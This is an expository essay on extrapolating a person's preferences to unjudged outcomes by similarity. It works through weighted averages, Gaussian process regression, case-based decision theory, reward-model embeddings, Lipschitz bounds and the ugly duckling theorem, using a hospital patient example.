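# Extrapolating human preferences from similarity between outcomes

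## The problem of outcomes that nobody has judged

Preference extrapolation is the prediction of what a person would prefer among outcomes they have never judged, based on outcomes they have. Designers of recommender systems and decision aids have worked on small versions of this problem for decades, because a program has to guess which film or medical treatment someone would choose without asking about every one. The problem matters more for AI systems that act on people's behalf, since they may be able to bring about situations that nobody had in mind when stating what they wanted. One proposal is to measure how similar a new outcome is to those the person has judged, and to use the known preferences to predict how the person would judge the new one.

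### Outcomes, preferences and utility

An outcome is a state of the world, or a course of events, that someone can prefer to another. Objects are not outcomes in this sense. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person's choice between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Her preference is about the warm room or the finished shelter.

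The same entry defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and ranks one item against another. A person who calls an outcome "good" has not said what it is better than, so anyone who collects such ratings has to assume a common reference point.

Utility is a number for each outcome, chosen so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with three holidays. Suppose someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Any three numbers represent that ranking if Cardiff's is the highest and Amsterdam's the lowest. These are ordinal utilities, which don't measure the gaps between the holidays. To measure the gaps, we can ask the person what chance of Cardiff would make a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If the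 answer is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. We can choose other end points, and with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4. Utilities measured this way are cardinal.

The difference matters for extrapolation because methods based on similarity usually take a weighted average of known utilities, and averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. For example, two outcomes with ordinal utilities of 2 and 4 average 3, while two with utilities of 0 and 5 average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of the four outcomes the same but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is now higher than the first pair's.

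### Why no list of judged cases is long enough

A judged case is an outcome that a person has already evaluated through a rating, a choice or a statement, and a new case is one they have not evaluated. If the set of outcomes is small and closed, we can ask the person about new cases in advance. For example, comparing fifty films two at a time takes 1,225 comparisons, which is tedious but feasible.

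Nobody can list in advance every situation that an AI system might face. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 33 legal questions that people might put to an AI system, and asked 20 legal experts what would affect their view of an appropriate answer. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts' views depended on where the company operates, whether its advertisers also collect data, whether minors play, what kind of data the company gathers and what its terms of service say. If each of those five considerations had only three settings, the question would have 243 versions. Feng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write such variants, and designed a task in which members of the public judge them. This lengthens the list of judged cases, but they intend the list as a stock of precedents for cases that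 the AI has not seen, so they assume that such cases will remain.

The concepts people used in their earlier judgements can break down in new cases, and this is probably a harder problem than the sheer number of cases. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls it model splintering. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compared it to the disappearance of the ether from physics. The results that physicists had built on the ether did not all suddenly become wrong, but someone had to find a new framework and extend them into it. An everyday word like "alive" can break down in a similar way. A person who has only thought about the dead and about living people who are aware has never needed to decide whether she values the life or the awareness.

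Training an AI system on people's ratings makes the problem worse. Developers commonly fit a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the system to score highly on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that the optimised system produces a different distribution of responses from the one the feedback covers. The training therefore moves the system away from the cases people have judged. Sending every new case back to people is also limited, because some tasks become too complex for humans to judge, as the AI Safety Book's *Preferences* mentions.

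### Carrying a judgement over by similarity

A similarity measure gives each pair of outcomes a number for how alike they are. The proposal is to compare a new outcome with every outcome the person has judged, and to predict its utility by giving the most similar ones the most weight. Nobody has to write down in general terms what the person values, which is an advantage if human values are complex and difficult to specify, as Muehlhauser and Helm argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

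Courts have long worked in a similar way. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) describes a judge who looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to a new dispute. Caputo compares the judge and these precedents to an AI model and its training data. But Caputo also notes that precedents may support several extensions equally well, and then the judge has to choose among them on other grounds, such as justice or policy.

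Suppose a hospital patient values awareness and not bare survival. She has judged "I recover and go home" good and "I die" bad, but she has not judged "I live on, permanently unconscious". Her heart would still beat and she would still breathe, so her body would be far more like that of a recovered patient than a corpse. In the respect she cares about, though, this outcome is like dying, because she would experience nothing. A system that measures surface similarity, meaning likeness in physical make-up, appearance or wording, would rate the outcome good, as she rated going home. A system that measures value-relevant similarity, meaning likeness in the features her preferences depend on, would rate it bad, as she rated dying.

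Her two judgements fit a person who wants a living body just as well as a person who wants to be aware, because one judged case has both features and the other has neither. One more question would settle which she wants, but someone has to think of it and ask her before the system acts. The same is true for every other pair of features that have so far always occurred together.

### Three questions about the proposal

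Saying that extrapolation by similarity "works" may mean that it predicts what people will prefer, shows what they ought to endorse, or describes how preferences arise. Each claim needs different evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to test, because a researcher can hold back some of a person's judgements, predict them from the rest and count the errors. The researcher must still decide what to predict, since the preferences people state can differ from those their choices reveal. For the patient, a natural standard is what she would say if someone described permanent unconsciousness to her.

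Endorsement requires more than accurate prediction. Suppose she had also judged "I use a wheelchair" to be bad, but only because she lacked knowledge that a month among wheelchair users would give her. A good similarity measure might extend that judgement to life with a prosthetic leg and correctly predict her reaction, but she would later consider that reaction mistaken. One way to allow for such errors is to use idealised preferences, which the AI Safety Book defines as those held with perfect information and judgement. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this type as a promising approach to machine ethics. Extrapolating from a person's actual judgements by similarity does not reveal her idealised ones unless those judgements were already well informed.

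When nobody has judged an outcome, there may be no preference to predict, which raises the question of how preferences arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three ways in which a ranking can be incomplete. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, typically because the person has not yet reflected or lacks some knowledge. Others have several possible resolutions, and it is undetermined which one the person will reach. A few have none; for example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The patient's gap has one resolution, since she already values awareness and only has to apply that value to her own case. Other people who hear about permanent unconsciousness for the first time may make up their minds as they answer. This is preference formation, in which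 a person acquires a preference they did not have before. A similarity measure could predict the result without resembling that process.

The number of such gaps depends on how one defines a preference. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences only represent choices or dispositions to choose, and since a person must always choose something, there are no gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and a person can lack such a judgement. The entry questions, for instance, whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

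### From similar people to similar outcomes

Early work on similarity and preferences compared people rather than outcomes. *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013), a 1998 conference paper that went online in 2013, addresses the number of questions needed to determine someone's utility function. A program for choosing a video could need so many that answering them would take as long as watching the film. Because tastes cluster, the program could instead ask a new user a few questions, find the earlier user with the closest preferences, and use that person's preferences as defaults where the new user's are unknown.

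"Closest" needs a definition, and the one that Ha and Haddawy introduced, the probabilistic distance, is the chance that two people rank a randomly chosen pair of outcomes differently. For *n* outcomes it is

distance = (number of pairs that the two people rank differently) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Their example concerns an evening out in Milwaukee. Xaviera likes the blues pub best, then a film, then basketball. Yvette likes basketball best, then the pub, then a film. They disagree on two of the three pairs, so the distance between them is 2/3. Zelda's order is the exact reverse of Xaviera's, so the distance between those two is 1. The measure needs only the rankings, which is convenient because the sizes of different people's utilities can't be compared in utility theory without further assumptions.

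Ha and Haddawy tried the measure in a system called MovieFinder, recording the full preferences of ten graduate students over 50 films. They then replayed one student's answers step by step, and the set of closest matches shrank towards preferences equivalent to the student's own. Because that student's preferences were already among the ten on file, the test shows only that the distance can find a matching record when one exists. It leaves open whether a new user's closest match is a good guide to that user's preferences. Better support came from DIVA, a later film recommender, in which the probabilistic distance gave more accurate recommendations than the standard correlation measure.

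That result appears in the follow-up, *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013), which applied the method to preferences about survival instead of films. Students at the University of Michigan had answered 42 questions about gambles on survival. They were asked how many certain years in good health, ending in a sudden and fairly painless death, were worth as much to them as an even chance of a shorter or a longer span. Only 3 of the 38 students with usable data had given answers that were all consistent with a single utility function. It seems that people's judgments can be unreliable even before anyone extrapolates from them. To deal with the inconsistency, Ha and colleagues kept a randomly assembled set of compatible answers for each student.

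They also assumed that everyone prefers longer survival to shorter. This is hard to dispute for years in good health, but it gives the wrong answer for the unconscious patient. Surveying more students would not have exposed the error, because none of the questions concerned survival without awareness, and a neighbour can supply only judgements that he or she has made.

Differences between people are still a problem. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether 24 reward models could pick the response that suited a particular user's preferences, and the best model did so 49.27% of the time. But even a perfect score would not help with an outcome that no user has judged. Extrapolating preferences to such an outcome requires similarity between outcomes rather than between people.

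Luke Muehlhauser's tutorial on preferences in AI, posted on the forum LessWrong, divided the field into four steps: acquiring preferences from a user, modelling them mathematically, representing them in a formal language and reasoning with them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Preference* sets out the same steps. Muehlhauser treated predicting unlisted preferences as a routine job for machine learning. In a 2012 comment on the tutorial, a reader wondered whether extrapolation had been dropped from the list, since a system would need some way to deal with outcomes that nobody could have foreseen when writing the questionnaire. Another reader warned that similarity to a wish is brittle once a powerful optimiser tries to grant it.

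Later proposals took up the missing step. Armstrong's research agenda for turning a person's preferences into a utility function, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) summarised for a podcast, leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI. One stage groups partial preferences by similarity and then generalises them to all possible outcomes. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) made the idea testable. Its example is a robot assistant that steals some candy and receives a penalty from its owner. The robot should learn to avoid both stealing candy and similar actions that the owner would consider harmful, without having to try each one. This works only if the robot's measure of similarity between actions matches the owner's. In the experiments, the learner has only a table of similarities between pairs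 of actions and the feedback on actions it has already taken.

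## How a similarity measure produces a prediction

The hospital patient has judged two outcomes, recovery and death. Suppose their utilities are +1 and −1, and that similarity is measured from 0 to 1, with every outcome having a similarity of 1 to itself. Recovery and death have a similarity of 0.2. The new outcome, permanent unconsciousness, has a similarity of 0.8 to recovery and 0.3 to death, because the measure depends mostly on the state of the body. There are several ways to turn these numbers into a predicted utility for permanent unconsciousness.

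### Copying and averaging

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the utility of the most similar judged case. Here that case is recovery, so the prediction is +1. The method ignores everything else the patient has said. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* gives the example of a physician who operates only if surgery worked on the most similar earlier patient. A single success would lead this physician to operate, however many times surgery had failed on slightly less similar patients.

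A weighted average uses all the judged cases. We multiply each known utility *u* by that case's similarity *s* to the new one, add up the results and divide by the total similarity:

prediction = (*s*₁*u*₁ + *s*₂*u*₂ + …) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

For the patient this is (0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1)) ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.45.

An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so this method never predicts that an outcome is worse than death or better than recovery. The method also counts near-duplicates separately. Suppose the patient had also given +1 to "I recover and go home a day later", which has the same similarity of 0.8 to the new case. The average would rise from 0.45 to 0.68, although the extra rating would add almost no new information.

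### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression corrects for duplicates and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It starts by treating the utility of every outcome as an unknown number with a bell-curve distribution. The kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) is the covariance between the utilities of outcomes *x* and *x*′, meaning how much they tend to be high or low together. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore a strong assumption, made before the patient has judged either outcome, that their utilities are likely to be close.

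*Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), uses the squared exponential kernel as its running example. If a list of numbers describes each outcome, this kernel is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−|*x* − *x*′|² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where |*x* − *x*′| is the distance between the two lists. The length-scale ℓ is roughly how far one has to move before the utility can change much.

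Once the patient has judged some cases, we keep only the possible utilities that agree with her judgements. For a new case *x*∗, this leaves a bell curve with

prediction = k∗ᵀK⁻¹y

variance = *k*(*x*∗, *x*∗) − k∗ᵀK⁻¹k∗

The symbols are:

- y is the list of judged utilities, here (1, −1).
- K is the table of similarities among the judged cases, here with rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and K⁻¹ is its matrix inverse.
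- k∗ is the list of similarities between the new case and each judged case, here (0.8, 0.3). The ᵀ turns it from a column into a row, so that the product is a single number.
- *k*(*x*∗, *x*∗) is the new case's similarity to itself, here 1. It is also the variance of its utility before anyone has judged anything.

The inverse K⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1), all divided by 0.96, so K⁻¹y is (1.25, −1.25). The prediction is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.625. The second term of the variance is 0.66, so the variance is 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. Under a normal distribution with mean 0.625 and variance 0.34, the chance that the outcome has positive utility is about 86%.

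The prediction is higher than the weighted average because K⁻¹ accounts for the similarity between the judged cases. Recovery and death have a similarity of 0.2, so anything with a similarity of 0.8 to recovery would be expected to have a similarity of about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to death. Only the rest of the 0.3 similarity to death counts as separate evidence, so death gets a weight of about 0.15 and recovery about 0.77. The same correction limits the effect of the duplicate. If the two versions of recovery have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, adding the second moves the prediction only from 0.625 to 0.63.

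People's ratings are also noisy, so the method adds a noise variance to the diagonal of K. With a noise variance of 0.2, the prediction for the patient shrinks to 0.5 and its variance rises to 0.44.

Now suppose we use a measure that mostly compares awareness and swaps the two similarities, so that the unconscious state has a similarity of 0.3 to recovery and 0.8 to death. The weighted average becomes −0.45, and the Gaussian process gives −0.625, again with a variance of 0.34. The patient's judgements are the same as before, so the change of measure alone has reversed the prediction.

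The variance does not show whether the kernel is right, because it depends only on the similarities and not on y. *Regression* describes this independence from y as a property of the Gaussian distribution. A low variance therefore means that, if the kernel is right, the judged cases cover the new one well. A designer has to account for doubt about the kernel separately. For example, someone who thought the two measures equally likely to be right would predict 0, with a variance of 0.34 + 0.625² = 0.73.

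### Learning from choices instead of ratings

So far the patient has supplied numbers, which people often find hard. The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* point out that their scale is also meaningless if her utilities are only ordinal. Asking which of two outcomes she prefers avoids both problems.

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to use such choices. They assume that each outcome *x* has a hidden utility *f*(*x*), and give these utilities the same Gaussian process starting point as before. The chance that a person prefers *v* to *u* is then

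P(*v* preferred to *u*) = Φ((*f*(*v*) − *f*(*u*)) ÷ √2σ)

where σ is the amount of noise in the person's judgement of each outcome, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the two utilities are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as *v* gets better.

This model has no exact solution like the one for ratings, so the algorithm searches for the most probable set of hidden utilities and approximates the uncertainty around it with a bell curve. Chu and Ghahramani proved that the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck on a second-best answer. The prediction for a new case is k∗ᵀβ, where β lists one weight for each judged case.

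Suppose the patient has told us only that she prefers recovery to death. Recovery then gets some positive weight *b* and death gets −*b*. The predicted utility of unconsciousness is 0.8*b* − 0.3*b* = 0.5*b*, and that of recovery is 1*b* − 0.2*b* = 0.8*b*. The predicted utility of unconsciousness is therefore 62.5% of recovery's, as it was with ratings. The size of *b* depends on the noise, but the sign of the prediction depends only on which similarity is larger, so swapping the 0.8 and the 0.3 would give −0.5*b*.

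The method can also compare two new cases, *r* and *s*. It divides the difference between their predicted utilities by σ∗, where

σ∗² = 2σ² + variance of *r* + variance of *s* − 2 × covariance of *r* and *s*

and applies Φ to the result. The covariance matters when the two cases are alike. We may have little idea how the patient would value permanent unconsciousness, but most of that uncertainty applies equally to unconsciousness at home and in hospital, and it cancels when she compares them.

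Learning from pairs also takes less computation than the number of pairs suggests. The similarity table has one row for each distinct outcome, so all 1,225 comparisons among fifty films need a table of only fifty rows. Later work has made the model of the chooser more realistic. For example, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers models of people who can't tell similar options apart and people who have several conflicting utilities.

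### Case-based decision theory

Chu and Ghahramani fix the form of the similarity measure and learn hidden utilities from choices. Decision theorists have asked when similarity can describe a person's choices at all. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people choose the act that did best in similar past situations. Their theory is meant for decisions in which nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. In one of their examples, a couple hiring a nanny can't imagine everything that might go wrong, so they read references from other households and give more weight to how a candidate did in households like their own.

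A case in this theory consists of a problem *q*, the act *a* that someone chose and the result *r*. A person who faces a new problem *p* gives each act the value

*U*(*a*) = sum of *s*(*p*, *q*) × *u*(*r*) over all remembered cases in which someone chose *a*

and takes the act with the highest value. If we apply the same sum to the patient's two judged cases, we get 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Because this is a sum and not an average, the zero point of the utility scale matters. Suppose act *a* gave a utility of 1 on each of ten occasions and act *b* gave 4 on each of two, and all the occasions are equally similar to the present one. The totals are 10 and 8, so the person chooses *a*. If we subtract 2 from every utility, the totals become −10 and 4, and the person chooses *b*. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the zero point as an aspiration level, the result the person regards as just good enough. If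 an act always gives results above that level, the person will keep choosing it and never try the alternatives.

An act that nobody has tried gets a value of zero, since there is nothing to add up. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Act Similarity in Case-Based Decision Theory*, find this implausible, because a buyer would then be no more likely to choose a house in a familiar neighbourhood than in an unknown one. They therefore extend the similarity measure to cover acts as well as problems.

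The theory also comes with axioms, which concern how a person would rank acts given different sets of remembered cases. In the version in Gilboa and Schmeidler's book there are four:

- Ranking: given any memory, the person can rank all the acts consistently.
- Combination: if two separate memories both favour *a* over *b*, so does the combined memory.
- Archimedean: if one memory strictly favours *a* over *b*, enough repetitions of it will outweigh any other memory.
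- Diversity: for any four acts, and any order of them, some memory leads the person to rank them in that order.

Two physicians at different hospitals might have seen different patients but both recommend treatment *a* over treatment *b*. A patient who sees no need for the two to meet and pool their experience is implicitly relying on the combination axiom.

If someone's rankings satisfy all four axioms, each case can be given a number for how much it supports each act, and the person ranks acts by their total support. Of the simpler methods, nearest-neighbour prediction breaks the Archimedean axiom, as the surgery example shows, and the weighted average can break the combination axiom. Suppose that in one set of tosses, coin *a* lands heads 110 times in 1,000 and coin *b* 10 times in 100. In a second set, *a* lands heads 90 times in 100 and *b* 800 times in 1,000. Coin *a* has the better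 average in each set, but *b* has the better average in the combined data, with 810 heads in 1,100 tosses to *a*'s 200.

Gilboa and Schmeidler reply that such data would suggest that the two sets of tosses were not really alike, perhaps because the tossing machines differed. This seems right, but then the axiom's reliability depends on how well the cases are described. They also say that combination fails when people learn from experience which similarities matter.

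The axioms establish only that a person's choices look as if support from past cases adds up, not that the similarities are correct. The rankings in the theorem also don't separate similarity from utility. If someone repeats an act after a certain result, she may have liked the result and thought the two problems similar, or disliked it and thought them opposites. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) derives both quantities from preferences, but its axioms need different data, such as how the person says she would choose if the same act had led to a different result.

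For extrapolating preferences, I think the bigger limitation is that the theory already assumes a utility for every remembered result. It gives a way to use similarity to judge which act is likely to turn out well, but gives no way to value an unfamiliar result. The most general version covers results the person has never experienced, but it assumes that the person can imagine their utility, which is what we are trying to find in the patient's case.

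### Far from every judged case

The methods differ most when a new outcome has little in common with anything the person has judged. Suppose an outcome has a similarity of 0.008 to recovery and 0.003 to death, each a hundredth of the original figure.

| Method | Similarities 0.8 and 0.3 | Swapped | Similarities 0.008 and 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Weighted average | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
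| Similarity-weighted sum | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.005 |
| Gaussian process | +0.625 (variance 0.34) | −0.625 (variance 0.34) | +0.006 (variance 1.00) |

The first two methods give the same answer as before because they use only the relative sizes of the similarities. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the weighted average also has an odd jump at zero similarity. If the person remembers only one case, the prediction equals that case's utility for any positive similarity, however small, but drops to zero when the similarity is exactly zero.

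In a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel, such as the squared exponential, all the similarities in k∗ shrink towards zero as the new case moves away from the judged ones. The prediction returns to the prior mean, which is the utility the model gives an outcome before it is fitted to any judgements, and the variance returns to its original value. The prior mean is usually zero, which according to *Regression* is for simplicity of notation. But on the patient's scale, zero is halfway between recovery and death, so the model predicts that a completely unfamiliar outcome is better than dying.

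A more cautious designer could set the prior mean to −1. This lowers the prediction for unconsciousness only from 0.625 to 0.54, but it gives a completely unfamiliar outcome the same utility as death. Case-based decision theory involves a similar choice of default value, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) interpret as the aspiration level in *Case-Based Optimization*.

A linear model, by contrast, multiplies each feature of an outcome by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it extends any trend in the judged cases indefinitely. Suppose someone rates sleeping five hours a night at −1 and seven hours at +1. A straight line through these points rises by 1 for each extra hour and predicts a utility of +14 for twenty hours. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of an hour or so would predict about zero.

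Continuing the trend is sometimes better. Someone who prefers ten healthy years to one would probably prefer sixty to ten. But if the judged cases stop at ten years and the length-scale is short, the Gaussian process's prediction returns to zero, which ranks sixty years below ten. With either method, the judged cases alone are not enough to determine whether a trend continues.

Uncertainty grows away from the data in both the distance-based Gaussian process and a Bayesian linear model. In the Gaussian process it levels off at the prior variance, while in the linear model it keeps growing with the size of the features. *Regression* shows that the Bayesian linear model is also a Gaussian process, with a kernel that multiplies the features of two outcomes together instead of measuring the distance between them. So the choice of kernel also determines how the model behaves far from the data.

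### Similarity inside reward models

Most developers train a reward model on pairs of answers from a language model, where people preferred one answer in each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that the usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It resembles Chu and Ghahramani's formula but replaces Φ with the logistic function, another S-shaped curve.

Developers don't write a similarity measure for a reward model, but training produces one. In the common design, a language model turns a question and its answer into an embedding, a list of numbers *h*, and a final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a preferred answer and a rejected answer changes the score of an answer the model has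 not seen:

change in score = η*g* × (*h*ₙₑᵥᵥ · *h*ₚᵣₑ𝒻ₑᵣᵣₑ𝒹 − *h*ₙₑᵥᵥ · *h*ᵣₑⱼₑ𝒸ₜₑ𝒹)

The three *h*'s are the embeddings of the new, preferred and rejected answers. The dot means multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding up the products, which measures their similarity. The step size η is a positive constant, and *g* is also positive, and larger when the model currently scores the pair wrongly. The new answer's score therefore rises if the answer is more similar to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. With the patient's numbers, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.3, the same difference that decided the Gaussian process prediction from a single choice. If the final layer's weights start at zero, the score after training is a sum of such differences over all the training pairs.

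This derivation holds the embeddings fixed and trains only the final layer. Developers often train the whole model, which also changes the embeddings and therefore the similarity measure. Razin and colleagues trained the whole model in their experiments, and the results still matched the theory. In one test, they trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, then tested them on reworded answers. Reward models of the common design ranked every reworded pair correctly. A second type, which calculates its score from the probability a language model gives to the exact words, ranked only about 2% correctly. The common design did lose some accuracy on reworded answers in a more realistic chat dataset, and it had no clear advantage when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

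The final layer is a linear model, so the score continues its trends across the space of embeddings and does not return to a neutral value. Some researchers add an estimate of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to do this, including a Bayesian version of the final layer. For an answer with embedding *z*, the uncertainty is √(*z*ᵀH⁻¹*z*), where H is a matrix built from the differences between the embeddings in each training pair. In the paper's simplified form, reversing every preference in the data would leave H unchanged. As with the patient, the uncertainty shows how well the comparisons cover a new answer, provided that the embeddings capture what people care about.

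In those experiments, methods that kept the embeddings fixed did much better with a language model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with a general-purpose one. Even then, answers with similar embeddings can still differ in value. According to *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), such answers usually get similar rewards in tasks with a definite goal, but often get quite different ones in open-ended tasks. The paper's model learns a range of plausible rewards for each answer, which is wider where similar answers have received different rewards.

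## What a similarity measure must satisfy to carry value

The prediction for the hospital patient changed sign when the similarity measure changed, so a measure has to meet some condition before anyone can rely on it. The condition is easiest to write with a distance *d*(*x*, *y*), which is small when two outcomes are alike. Outcomes a short distance apart must be close in value:

|*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

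Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The constant *L* is the most that utility can change for each unit of distance.

### Bounds on a new case

Suppose a person gives outcome A a utility of 10 and outcome B a utility of 0, the distance between A and B is 2, and *L* is 5. The two utilities just satisfy the condition, because they differ by 10 and 5 × 2 = 10.

A new case at a distance of 0.5 from A can differ from A in utility by at most 2.5, so its utility lies between 7.5 and 12.5. If the case is at a distance of 2.5 from B, that distance only limits its utility to between −12.5 and 12.5, which adds no information. The new case is therefore better than B, but it could be slightly better or worse than A.

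The utility of a case at a distance of 3 from both A and B is much less certain. A allows −5 to 25 and B allows −15 to 15, so the utility can be anywhere from −5 to 15. The new case could be worse than B, better than A or somewhere in between.

A Gaussian process replaces these strict limits with probabilities. In the patient's example, if two outcomes have a similarity of 0.8, the difference between their utilities has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63. Before she has judged any outcomes, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 600 that two such outcomes are at least as far apart in value as recovery and death.

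The condition requires outcomes that are close together to have similar values, but outcomes that are far apart may also have the same value. Leaving out a relevant feature is therefore a worse mistake than adding an irrelevant one, such as the colour of the ward. An irrelevant feature increases distances and widens the bounds, but the bounds remain true, whereas leaving out a relevant feature can make them false. For example, a measure that recorded only heartbeat and breathing would put permanent unconsciousness at a distance of zero from recovery. Since the patient values the two differently, no *L* could satisfy the condition.

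### Choosing the constant

The judged cases set a minimum for *L* but not a maximum. A and B differ by 10 in utility over a distance of 2, so *L* is at least 5. It could be higher, because utility may change more steeply among outcomes that nobody has judged. If *L* were 20, the case at 0.5 from A could have any utility from 0 to 20.

Almost any measure meets the condition if *L* is large enough, but the bounds then exclude very little. In the patient's case, if distance is 1 minus similarity, the measure that mostly compares bodies puts permanent unconsciousness 0.2 from recovery and 0.7 from death. With an *L* of 3, its utility must lie between 0.4 and 1.1, which excludes the −1 she would give it. *L* must be at least 10 to allow −1, and at 10 the bounds run from −1 to 3, so the outcome could be as bad as death or better than recovery.

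Under the measure that mostly compares awareness, the distances swap. An *L* of 3 then gives bounds of −1.1 to −0.4, which include the right answer. But her ratings of recovery and death are consistent with an *L* of 3 under both measures, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other.

Preferences with sharp thresholds cause a similar problem. Someone applying for a visa may care a lot whether the form arrives a minute before the deadline or a minute after it. If we measure distance in minutes, *L* has to be very large. We can fix this by adding "before or after the deadline" as a feature, but only if we already know that the deadline matters.

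### The circularity argument

There is always a measure that meets the condition, namely the difference in value itself:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)|

With this distance, an *L* of 1 works for every pair of outcomes, whatever the person's preferences. The claim that some similarity measure works is therefore trivially true and is no evidence for the proposal. To compute this distance for a new case, we would need its utility, which is what we were trying to predict. The proposal depends on whether anyone can specify a good measure without already knowing the values.

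Knowing which features matter to a person requires less information than knowing the person's values in full. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every outcome, which gives 1,024 possible outcomes, and a person cares about only two of the features. The outcomes then fall into four groups, and one judgement about each group settles all 1,024. A designer who knew only which two features mattered would have a very useful measure. However, knowing that the other eight don't matter is also knowing something about the person's values, and the designer still has to learn it somehow.

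One reply to the circularity argument is that people with opposite preferences can use the same measure, so it can't just restate their values. They can share it because reversing the sign of every utility leaves the size of every difference unchanged. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a measure of creditworthiness, which one advertiser can use to find people with low credit and another to find people with good credit.

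But the circular measure also passes this test, because |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)| is the same for a person and for someone with exactly opposite utilities. Anyone who has this measure and knows the utilities of two outcomes of unequal value can work out the utility of every other outcome. A measure can therefore leave out which direction a person prefers and still contain almost everything else about their values.

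The reply also assumes that both people care about the same features. A second patient might value a living body whether or not she is aware. She rates recovery +1 and death −1, as the first patient does, but would rate permanent unconsciousness +1. The two have made identical judgements so far, so if one measure and one *L* are to satisfy the condition for both, the bounds for permanent unconsciousness must include both −1 and +1.

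For example, a shared measure could add 1 to the distance for a difference in heartbeat and 1 for a difference in awareness. Permanent unconsciousness is then 1 from recovery and 1 from death. Each patient's preferences require an *L* of 2, so the bounds on the value of permanent unconsciousness are −1 and +1. The measure is correct for both patients, but it can't be used to predict what either would say. One measure can therefore serve people who want opposite things from the same features, but it needs more judgements from each person if they care about different features.

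### Why counting shared properties fails

A measure that required no knowledge of values would avoid the circularity. One such measure would count everything two outcomes have in common, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that this count is the same for every pair.

His argument treats a property as the set of things that have it. The patient's three outcomes form eight sets, including the empty one:

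| Property | Recovery | Permanent unconsciousness | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart beats | yes | yes | no |
| Has no experiences | no | yes | yes |
| Is either aware or dead | yes | no | yes |
| Is aware | yes | no | no |
| Is alive but not aware | no | yes | no |
| Is dead | no | no | yes |
| Was once a patient | yes | yes | yes |
| Is both alive and dead | no | no | no |

If every set of outcomes counts as a property, then each pair among recovery, permanent unconsciousness and death shares exactly two properties. Recovery and permanent unconsciousness, for example, share a beating heart and having once been a patient. With *n* outcomes, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, which is 256 for ten outcomes.

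This result is called the ugly duckling theorem, because by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Satosi Watanabe, who proved it, concluded that similarity depends on giving some properties more weight than others. Without such weights, the methods of extrapolation stop working, because any two different outcomes are equally similar. A weighted average then becomes the plain average of the judged utilities, and for the patient the prediction would be 0 for every new outcome.

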